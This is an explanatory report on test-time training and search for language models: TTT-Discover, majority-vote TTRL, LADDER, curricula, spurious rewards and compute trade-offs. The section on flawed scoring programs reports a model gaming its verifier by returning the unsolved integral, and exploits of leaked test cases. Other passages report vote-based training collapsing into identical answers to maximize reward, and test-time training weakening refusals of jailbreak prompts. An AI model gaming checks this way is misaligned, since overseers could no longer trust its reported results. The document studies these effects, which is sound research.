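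No single value of β works throughout training. A large β makes training unstable early on, when scores vary a lot, and a small β has almost no effect later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts. It raises β until the weights are a fixed distance from equal, which is the distance they would be if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally. For the first example above, this rule gives a β of about 51. TTT-Discover also compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

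### What 25,600 attempts achieved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained a new adapter for each problem. Each run had 50 steps. In each step, the model made 512 attempts, 64 from each of eight starting points, and the system then updated the adapter once. The researchers estimate that a run costs about $500. As a baseline, they took the best of 25,600 independent attempts from the frozen model. This matches the number of attempts in a training run but not the extra computation used for training.

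| Problem | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel, first test machine, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
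| Geometry programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling programming contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound by 0.000003, to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it by another 0.000048. However, the frozen model's best independent attempt also beat AlphaEvolve's record, by more than a third of that amount. TTT-Discover's step function has 600 pieces and is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's has 95 and is symmetric.

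The autocorrelation inequalities concern a function's convolution with itself, which measures how much the function overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy of itself. For the first inequality, the aim is to minimize the peak of this convolution for a function of a given total size. The model began with gradient-based optimization, which lowered the bound to about 1.510, and then mostly used linear programming, which reached 1.504. The final gains came from concentrating on the few positions where the convolution was closest to its peak. No one suggested these changes to the model during the run.

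TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover's kernel for it took 15% less time than the best human entry on the H100 chip, and about 50% less on the older A100, which wasn't used in training. The competition's organisers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. They also warned that its use of low-precision numbers, though within the rules, could cause errors in larger programs.

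Some of the other improvements were smaller or harder to interpret. In the geometry contest, TTT-Discover started from an AI-written program that would have placed fifth and improved it enough to beat the human winner by about 0.01%. For the gene data, reviewer Eric Sun of MIT cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology, which is an example of the wider problem of flawed scoring programs.

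TTT-Discover did worse than earlier results on two problems and matched the best known results on a third, packing circles into a square. Its result for the second autocorrelation inequality was 0.959, below AlphaEvolve's 0.961. Its kernel for MLA, which is part of DeepSeek's language models, ran slightly slower than the best human kernel on all three test machines, though the differences were within the margin of error. The team had trained on a different type of chip because too few of the target chips were available. The kernels also relied mainly on an automatic compiler instead of fine-grained optimization. The team reported every problem they tried, so these mixed results fairly represent how the method performs on problems of this kind.

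### Which parts of the method matter?

Unlike TTT-Discover, best-of-25,600 neither trains the model nor builds on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by running reduced versions of TTT-Discover on the TriMul kernel. They timed the kernels themselves, so their numbers differ slightly from the official ones.

| Training | Starting points | Best kernel, microseconds |
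|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best solution so far | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the biggest difference, cutting the time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds with no training. Training without it achieved almost nothing. Adding training to it cut the time by a further 42%. Nearly all of that further gain depended on the entropic objective, since ordinary training on average reward reduced the time only from 2,061 to 1,986 microseconds. The exact rule for choosing starting points mattered less on this problem.

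Each version ran only once, on one problem, and the researchers say that more tuning might have helped the reduced versions. A later comparison suggests that the balance varies between problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran TTT-Discover's search with frozen weights on three of the mathematical problems:

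| Problem | Frozen, with earlier solutions | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 |

Training gave better results on all three, although Liu and colleagues took the trained scores from the original paper rather than repeating the runs. On the Erdős problem, the frozen search that reused earlier solutions did worse than the 25,600 independent attempts, which had reached 0.380906. Without training, reuse may therefore have helped little on this problem, although it was very important for the kernel.

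Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts. It reached only 0.380965 on the Erdős problem, worse than independent sampling. But OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long, and many attempts hit the model's 32,768-token limit before the answer was finished. The team left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original program. OpenEvolve's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well evolutionary search with a frozen model can work. Even so, it scored 0.70 on the gene data, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71.

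### ThetaEvolve and other related methods

ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues released two months before TTT-Discover, also trains a model on one open problem. It stores up to 10,000 programs and trains with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. The model loses reward for repeating a stored program, which would otherwise be a safe way to score well.

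Wang and colleagues compared trained and frozen models more carefully than TTT-Discover did, by running each version three times and giving the frozen model 100 steps and the trained one 65. The table shows the average results for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Problem | Trained, 65 steps | Frozen, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635984 | 2.635954 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9444 | 0.9418 |
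| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |
| Hadamard matrix problem (higher) | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |

The trained version scored better than the frozen one on all four problems, though sometimes by very little. But when Liu and colleagues reran the frozen version on the second autocorrelation inequality, it scored 0.9474, above the best of the three trained runs (0.9469).

These gains from GRPO seem to conflict with TTT-Discover's finding that training on average reward barely helps. The difference may be partly because ThetaEvolve rescales some rewards using manually chosen settings. For example, scores for the second autocorrelation inequality mostly fall between 0.90 and 0.96, so Wang and colleagues stretch that range and can give disproportionately more weight to scores near the record. The adaptive β has a similar effect without manual settings. The right rescaling settings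 also depended on the model. On the third inequality, the settings that worked for the 8-billion-parameter model gave a smaller model only part of its possible gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the model had learned by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, freezing it, and starting the search again. The trained model improved its packings faster than the original model did, and it also did better on problems it had never trained on. So at least some of what it learned was a general skill at improving programs. Learning the required output format does not explain this kind of gain, because when the researchers rewarded the small model only for correctly formatted edits on the third autocorrelation inequality, it did no better than the frozen model.

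Their results also suggest that building on earlier solutions matters. A version that always started from the same initial program did worse than a frozen model that could use the store of earlier solutions. Wang and colleagues explain that a model is extremely unlikely to write a record-breaking program in one go, so it has to learn from a series of smaller improvements.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with ThetaEvolve using similar 8-billion-parameter models. TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation inequality, against 1.50681 for ThetaEvolve, and 0.9472 against 0.9468 on the second. TTT-Discover used fewer attempts and a reportedly weaker version of the model. The researchers credit both the entropic objective and the PUCT rule, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

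Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite two other methods from 2025, EvoTune and MiGrATe, which combine reinforcement learning on one problem with the reuse of earlier attempts. They say that both rely largely on standard training or evolutionary methods, whereas TTT-Discover adapts its objective and its choice of starting points to the goal of finding a single outstanding solution.

### Successors in 2026

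Later work explores when to train, which attempts to reward, and which model to update. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps were best on a set of kernel-writing tasks, and that further training made the model worse by narrowing its range of answers too much. The paper attributes this to frequent, informative rewards, which teach the model what it needs very quickly. That can't be the full explanation, because TTT-Discover kept improving its TriMul kernel over 50 steps with the same kind of reward. The *Surprisal-Guided Selection* experiments used plain GRPO without a buffer of earlier solutions, and in TTT-Discover's own tests, training achieved little without one.

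*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) trains a model to choose which earlier experiment to build on and what to try next, and rewards any choice whose result ranks in the top 30%. This gives the model more to learn from than rewarding only the best result. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity, because a model that trains only on scores may stop exploring. On the Erdős and circle-packing problems, CURIO produced more varied programs than TTT-Discover at every stage measured.

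Training a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A small model learns during the run to suggest changes of strategy, and a larger frozen model turns the suggestions into complete programs. The weight updates affect only short strategic decisions, and the larger model keeps its full programming ability.

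All of these methods rely on scores that distinguish better attempts from worse ones. With a yes-or-no checker like AlphaProof's, every attempt may score zero, which makes all the entropic weights equal and leaves the model nothing to learn from. Unlike AlphaProof, TTT-Discover has no easier variants of the problem to practise on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call problems with yes-or-no scoring the most important direction for future work.

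*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) offers one way around the difficulty. Even a failed attempt often produces feedback other than its score, such as an error message. A model may give a better answer with that feedback in its context. The method trains the model to respond in the same way without the feedback, then repeats this with new attempts. What the model learns from many failures can therefore accumulate in its weights instead of filling up its context.

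This works only if the feedback includes more than the fact that an attempt failed. For example, if a program crashes on a particular input, the model has something specific to correct. The model must also be able to use the feedback, which is least likely on the hardest problems.

### Do the records still stand?

Other systems have since beaten TTT-Discover's records on both the Erdős problem and the first autocorrelation inequality. Lower values are better for both.

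| Source | Date | Erdős overlap | First autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |
| Together AI | April 2026 | 0.380871 | 1.502863 |
| Optimization constants collection | June 2026 | 0.380868 | 1.502862 |
| EurekAgent | June 2026 | 0.380870 | 1.502861 |
| Liu and colleagues | October 2026 | 0.380862 | 1.502745 |

Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026) come from AI agents working on open mathematical problems. The company then opened a public platform for such agents. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues compare this approach to how human researchers share partial results and build on each other's ideas. Two of them, Federico Bianchi and James Zou, had also worked on TTT-Discover. *A curated collection of optimization constants*, which Terence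 Tao maintains with two other mathematicians, lists the best known bounds but does not certify them.

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) gives frozen general-purpose coding agents a workspace, a hidden scoring program and a limited budget. Its mathematical results reportedly cost less than $17 each on average. This doesn't show that frozen agents could have made the original discoveries for that price, because these agents used a different model, GLM-5.1, and could search the web for existing solutions, including TTT-Discover's, which were already public.

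EurekAgent also produced a faster TriMul kernel than TTT-Discover for the A100 chip. When Xin and colleagues timed the leading kernels on their own machine, EurekAgent's took 2,005 microseconds, a human programmer's took 2,096, and TTT-Discover's took 2,248, so TTT-Discover no longer leads the human entries on that chip. The team did not test the H100, where TTT-Discover set its 1,161-microsecond record.

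The best values in the table come from a system that replaces TTT-Discover's training with written notes. Liu and colleagues kept the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and the same way of choosing starting points, but froze the model's weights. Every few steps, the model updates two sets of notes. One contains practical advice, such as how to avoid errors that made earlier programs fail. The other describes ideas that improved a score, so the model can try them on other solutions. In their efficiency tests, this took about 83% to 85% less computation than training and roughly half the time. The result suggests that a model can benefit from experience with a problem without changing its weights, at least when it can already understand and apply written advice.

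The upper bound for the Erdős constant has fallen by only 0.000065 since the best human result in 2016. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) raised the best lower bound to 0.37912, which is still about 0.0017 below the latest upper bound. Searching for better step functions can only reduce the upper bound, since raising the lower bound requires a proof that covers every possible function.

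## What does a system learn from when no one can check its answers?

AlphaProof needs Lean to check its proofs, and TTT-Discover needs a program that can score each attempt. A competition question in ordinary language comes with neither, so even when the question only asks for a number, no one tells the model during the test whether its answer is right. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own most common answer in place of the correct one. This method, majority-vote test-time RL, relies on the fact that a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than its answer on a single attempt.

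### Learning from a vote

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model trains on 32 of the 64 solutions, and the process then repeats with the updated model.

The table shows how this could go with ten solutions to a question whose correct answer is 12.

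| | Final answers | Rewarded answer | Rewards that match the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority | 12 five times, 10 twice, and 6, 14 and 18 once each | 12 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong majority | 18 four times, 12 three times, 10 twice, 6 once | 18 | 3 of 10 |
| Scattered answers | 18 twice, and eight other wrong answers once each | 18 | 8 of 10 |

With a right majority, the training is the same as it would be with an answer key. With a wrong majority, it makes 18 more likely and 12 less likely, so 18 will probably win the next vote by more. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of an idealised update on the probability *p* of the majority answer:

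p′ = k · p / (k · p + 1 − p)

The factor *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training penalises departures from the previous model. If *k* is 2, the second case develops like this:

| | 18 (wrong) | 12 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After one round | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| After two rounds | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| After three rounds | 84% | 8% | 8% |

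A real update moves only part of this distance. But He and colleagues prove that *p* approaches 1 as long as the same answer stays the majority answer, so the model ends up giving its first majority answer almost every time, whether it is right or wrong.

Zuo and colleagues call the third case a "lucky hit". When they began training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of difficult competition questions, its majority vote picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned 0. Still, whenever the majority answer is wrong, training reinforces only wrong solutions.

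### Gains on whole test sets

Zuo and colleagues train on a whole benchmark at once, so this is per-problem learning only in a loose sense. They then test the model on the same questions. For AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, they make 80 passes. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training. AMC and MATH-500 are also sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

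| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The mathematics gains are large, though a few models gained little, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when trained on the test questions with the correct answers.

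Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the length limit rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Accuracy on the easiest level rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. Accuracy on the hardest level, where the limit is less likely to be the main obstacle, rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

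### Practice problems with reliable answers

A system can avoid relying on votes by practising on related problems that a program can check, as AlphaProof does with variants of a theorem. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) does this for integrals, which are much easier to check than to solve. The model writes a tree of simpler variants of each integral and learns from its attempts to solve them. To check a solution, a program picks five random points and compares the solution with a numerical estimate of the integral over a short interval around each one. It accepts differences of up to 1%.

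One of their examples starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The first variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1), the second is 1/(x² + 1), and the last is 1/x². The first variant is much harder than the original, which simplifies to the second variant because its denominator is (x² + 1)². Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than the problems they came from. In one experiment, a symbolic algebra program could not solve about 8% of the variants within five seconds. A variant that the model never solves wastes computation but does not teach it anything false.

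Before the test, LADDER's first stage trains the model on variants of older problems. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 20-integral qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee from 50% to 73%. The second stage is test-time training, which LADDER also calls TTRL, although it involves no voting. For each integral the model still got wrong, it generated about 800 variants, trained on them for 100 steps, and then went back to its original weights. This solved three or four more integrals and raised the score to 90%.

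An integral counted toward the 90% if the model produced a correct answer at any point in the 100 steps, so this is not a single-attempt score. A better baseline is the frozen LADDER model with 100 attempts per integral, which solved fewer. The test-time stage also depended on the earlier training. When Simonds and Yoshiyama applied it to a model without that training, the model solved none of the additional integrals.

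In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) select existing practice problems instead of generating new ones. They draw on about 265,000 checkable tasks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Given a target, the system uses the model's internal representations to pick tasks that are relevant to it but differ from each other, since near-copies would teach little. The researchers call the selected tasks a test-time curriculum, and the model learns from rewards for its attempts at them. The approach extends the nearest-neighbour method of Hardt and Sun, and Hardt also co-wrote this paper.

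The table compares training Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 selected tasks with training it on the same number of randomly chosen tasks. CodeElo is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Target | Original model | Random tasks | Selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| CodeElo | 13.7% | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA | 49.1% | 56.5% | 58.4% |

Further reinforcement learning on random tasks produced more than half of each gain. Selecting tasks for the target added 6.6 points in programming but only about two or three on the other two benchmarks. With a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, random tasks led to a higher score on AIME 2025 (47.5%) than selected ones (45.8%). The scores are the highest each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

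Most of these curricula target a whole benchmark, but Hübotter and colleagues also built a separate one for each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions. The separate curricula did better than the shared one. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can benefit from training for one question without a way to check its answer to that question.

They also estimate how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from learning the required answer format. If A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies before and after training, and W₀ is the share of the original responses from which a program could extract an answer, then

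improvement in reasoning ≥ A₁ − A₀ / W₀

For example, suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, but only half of the original responses had a readable answer. If unreadable responses were no more likely to be correct than readable ones, the original reasoning could have been right up to 40% of the time. Better reasoning must then account for at least 10 of the 30 points. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's reasoning still improved substantially.

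Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored higher with curricula (59.2%) than with majority-vote test-time RL (52.6%), but Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored higher with voting (69.5% against 64.8%). Hübotter and colleagues suggest that a fixed collection of tasks limits how much a stronger model can learn. But unlike voting, curricula also work for tasks such as programming, where correct solutions can take many forms.

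### Random rewards and remembered problems

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues showed that some models improve almost as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
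|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting therefore beat the coin toss by only 5.7 points. The meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also repeated majority-vote test-time RL on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others, which conflicts with the 15-point gain Zuo and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. Training settings may explain some of the difference, since Zuo and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to them.

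A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even with meaningless rewards.

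Habits a model already has can grow stronger in training even when the rewards are random. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, which favors what the model already tends to write.

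*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, because the untrained model did far better without the official chat template.

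Memorisation cannot fully explain why random rewards improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a question. The model's accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no questions to remember, so the instruction alone must have been enough to bring out a useful way of responding. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from clipping, memorised benchmarks or the strength of the original model.

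These results weaken Zuo and colleagues' case for voting, since their largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models on benchmarks that those models had partly memorised. The results do not show that votes are useless. To measure what the votes add, a study needs a control run with random rewards, which the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and preferably questions newer than the model.

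### When agreement stops meaning correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from its own votes for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. At first it improved as fast as a model that learned from the correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps its accuracy peaked and then collapsed, even as its reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

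He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence. They tuned the training settings extensively, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Training on small test sets seems safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, its accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer per question. Once all its solutions agree, they earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. The trained model's majority answers were only modestly better than the original model's, so training may add little for a user who can already sample many answers and take a vote.

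Stability also depends on starting with enough correct votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on AIME 2025, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Its agreement with itself rose almost to 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Despite these failures, learning from votes can make the votes more accurate. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were right 66.4% of the time before test-time training and 85.2% afterwards. The formula for a single question can't explain this, because it only strengthens the first majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that the improvement comes from training on many questions together.

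Each question pushes the model's weights, and the weights move by the sum of the pushes. Suppose every question contributes one unit in a shared, useful direction, and every vote is wrong and adds five units in a random direction. With one question, the error is five times the useful part. With 256 questions, the useful parts add up to 256, but the random errors largely cancel and add up to only about 5 × √256 = 80. The ratio of error to useful signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of questions.

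Wilson and colleagues checked this by comparing updates based on votes with updates based on correct answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two pointed in the same direction on all five models they tested. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 usable questions, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to one another. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing 20% according to response length, so that all the errors favoured the same kind of answer, cut the update's similarity to the correct direction from about 1 to 0.29, where 0 means unrelated.

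Over a whole run, training with correct answers still improved accuracy more than training with votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. Doubling the batch did not close a similar gap earlier in training, so the gap must come from something other than the direction of individual updates.

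This explanation suggests that learning from votes will work poorly on one isolated problem, where there are no other questions to cancel an error. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect trouble when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate. A study by He and colleagues came close to testing the single-problem case by training a model separately on each of 25 problems, though it rewarded confidence rather than agreement. Training corrected the model's main answer on two problems, made it wrong on one, and left its correctness unchanged on the other 22.

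They also found that training on a problem the model kept getting wrong could correct its answers to two other problems. But the model had improved on the same two problems when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

Several methods are designed to stop wrong answers from winning the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with outside tools and gives verified ones more weight, which matters most on hard questions, where wrong majorities are more common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) weights votes by the model's confidence at each step and divides the solutions into subgroups, so that one early favourite doesn't determine every reward. Qwen3-8B scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 with this method, compared with 47.1% with ordinary voting. Confidence weighting can't help much when a model is confidently wrong, so outside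 checks look more promising.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. They also kept training stable, with similar accuracy, by taking all the votes from the original frozen model. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but that the resulting updates contained much less of the useful signal.

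### When the scoring program is wrong

A program that checks answers can also reward ones that don't solve the problem. In early versions of LADDER, the model learned to pass the check by returning the integration symbol itself. The program presumably evaluated the unsolved integral and found that it matched the original. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers and checked the final Integration Bee scores against the official solutions.

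Hübotter and colleagues found a similar weakness in two programming benchmarks, whose software had copied some of the hidden test cases into the prompt as examples. A model could pass by writing a separate response for each case without solving the general problem. The researchers removed all the examples from these prompts before running their experiments.

Rewards for confidence also have flaws. He et al. found that rewarding a response for its total probability led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

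Whether a model exploits a flaw depends partly on whether it happens to find the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after researchers had primed it to, whereas Qwen models of similar size did. Training on one problem gives a system thousands of chances to find a flaw in one scoring program. If it finds one, an objective like TTT-Discover's, which favours the highest score in each group, would reinforce the exploit especially quickly. There are still few published examples of this from training on one problem, and Simonds and Yoshiyama do not report how often their model cheated.

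### Effects on refusals and other skills

Training for one target can damage skills that the target doesn't need. After training on a test-time curriculum, Hübotter and colleagues' models did best on their target benchmark but much worse on unrelated ones. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority-vote test-time RL on one benchmark also improved performance on the others. However, most of Zuo and colleagues' benchmarks were mathematical, and Hübotter and colleagues found that skills transferred well between similar mathematics benchmarks too.

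Majority-vote training can also make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests, depending on how it already responds to them. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, into a set of mathematics questions. Models that usually refused the jailbreaks refused more often after training, but a small Qwen model that had complied with 78% of one type became more likely to comply.

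Refusals increased much more than harmful answers did. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so they win votes more easily than harmful answers, which vary and split the vote. This asymmetry is specific to voting, and other kinds of test-time training may not share it. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that test-time training can weaken a model's safeguards, and earlier research found that ordinary fine-tuning can do the same even when the user has no harmful intent.

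Restoring the original weights after each problem, as LADDER does, removes any such change from the model, but it does not undo what the adapted copy wrote or did while working on the problem. If updates carry over to the next problem, side effects can accumulate. There is little published data on how training on a single hard problem with a reliable verifier affects a model's refusals, and the voting experiments are only indirect evidence because they used mixed sets of questions.

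## Does updating the weights beat searching longer with a frozen model?

Instead of training for a single problem, a system could use the same computing power to search longer. The main argument for training is that a search makes little use of what it has already found. Rute (2024) made this argument to the Lean community in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, shortly after DeepMind announced AlphaProof. When a model samples proofs independently, no information passes from one attempt to the next, and the branches of a search tree share only the steps before they split.

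Suppose one branch of a proof has to show that x² + 1 is positive, and the search tries forty tactics before one works. If another branch has to show that y² + 2 is positive, a search with a frozen model may try the same forty again. Storing solved goals helps only if the identical goal recurs. Training on the first success makes the model more likely to suggest the tactic that worked on similar goals.

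Rute acknowledged that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but expected it to be worthwhile once a system spends hours or days on one problem. Rute hoped the AlphaProof paper would test this, but it did not compare training and search at equal compute. Rute also cited Pushmeet Kohli's remark that earlier approaches could not solve the Olympiad problems even with months of computing. But AlphaProof's generalist model was already much stronger than earlier provers, so their failures are weak evidence about what it could have done with months of search.

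### When training pays for itself

If training costs A and reduces the cost of the search from S₀ to S₁, then on a single problem it pays only if

A < S₀ − S₁

For example, a prover might have 10 plausible options at each step, and training might cut them to 3. For a proof of *d* steps, an exhaustive search examines up to 10^d final states (nodes) before training and 3^d afterwards. The table shows whether training saves compute overall if it uses as much compute as examining a million nodes.

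| Steps in the proof | Nodes before training | Nodes after training | Does training pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | No |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 729 | No, by a narrow margin |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 2,187 | Yes |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 531,441 | Yes |

At five steps, training would use less compute than searching longer only if the same update helped with at least eleven problems. At twelve steps, training reduces total compute by a factor of about 650,000, including the million nodes for training.

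That figure holds only if training never removes the right option. If each step has a 5% chance that the three remaining options exclude the right one, the narrowed search will contain the proof only 54% of the time. A prover that runs the full search whenever the narrowed one fails will examine about 460 billion nodes on average, so training roughly halves the number of nodes examined.

No one knows beforehand how long the shortest proof of a theorem is, so a system can't use the table to decide whether to train. A sensible policy is to search with the frozen model first and train only after using about A in compute without success. If training works and the remaining search then needs little compute, the total is never much more than twice that of the best choice. Aristotle and LADDER do something similar, training only on problems they have failed to solve.

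### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages. On the nine-by-nine board, with snapshots searching between 1 and 512 nodes per move, ten times as much training let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

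Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

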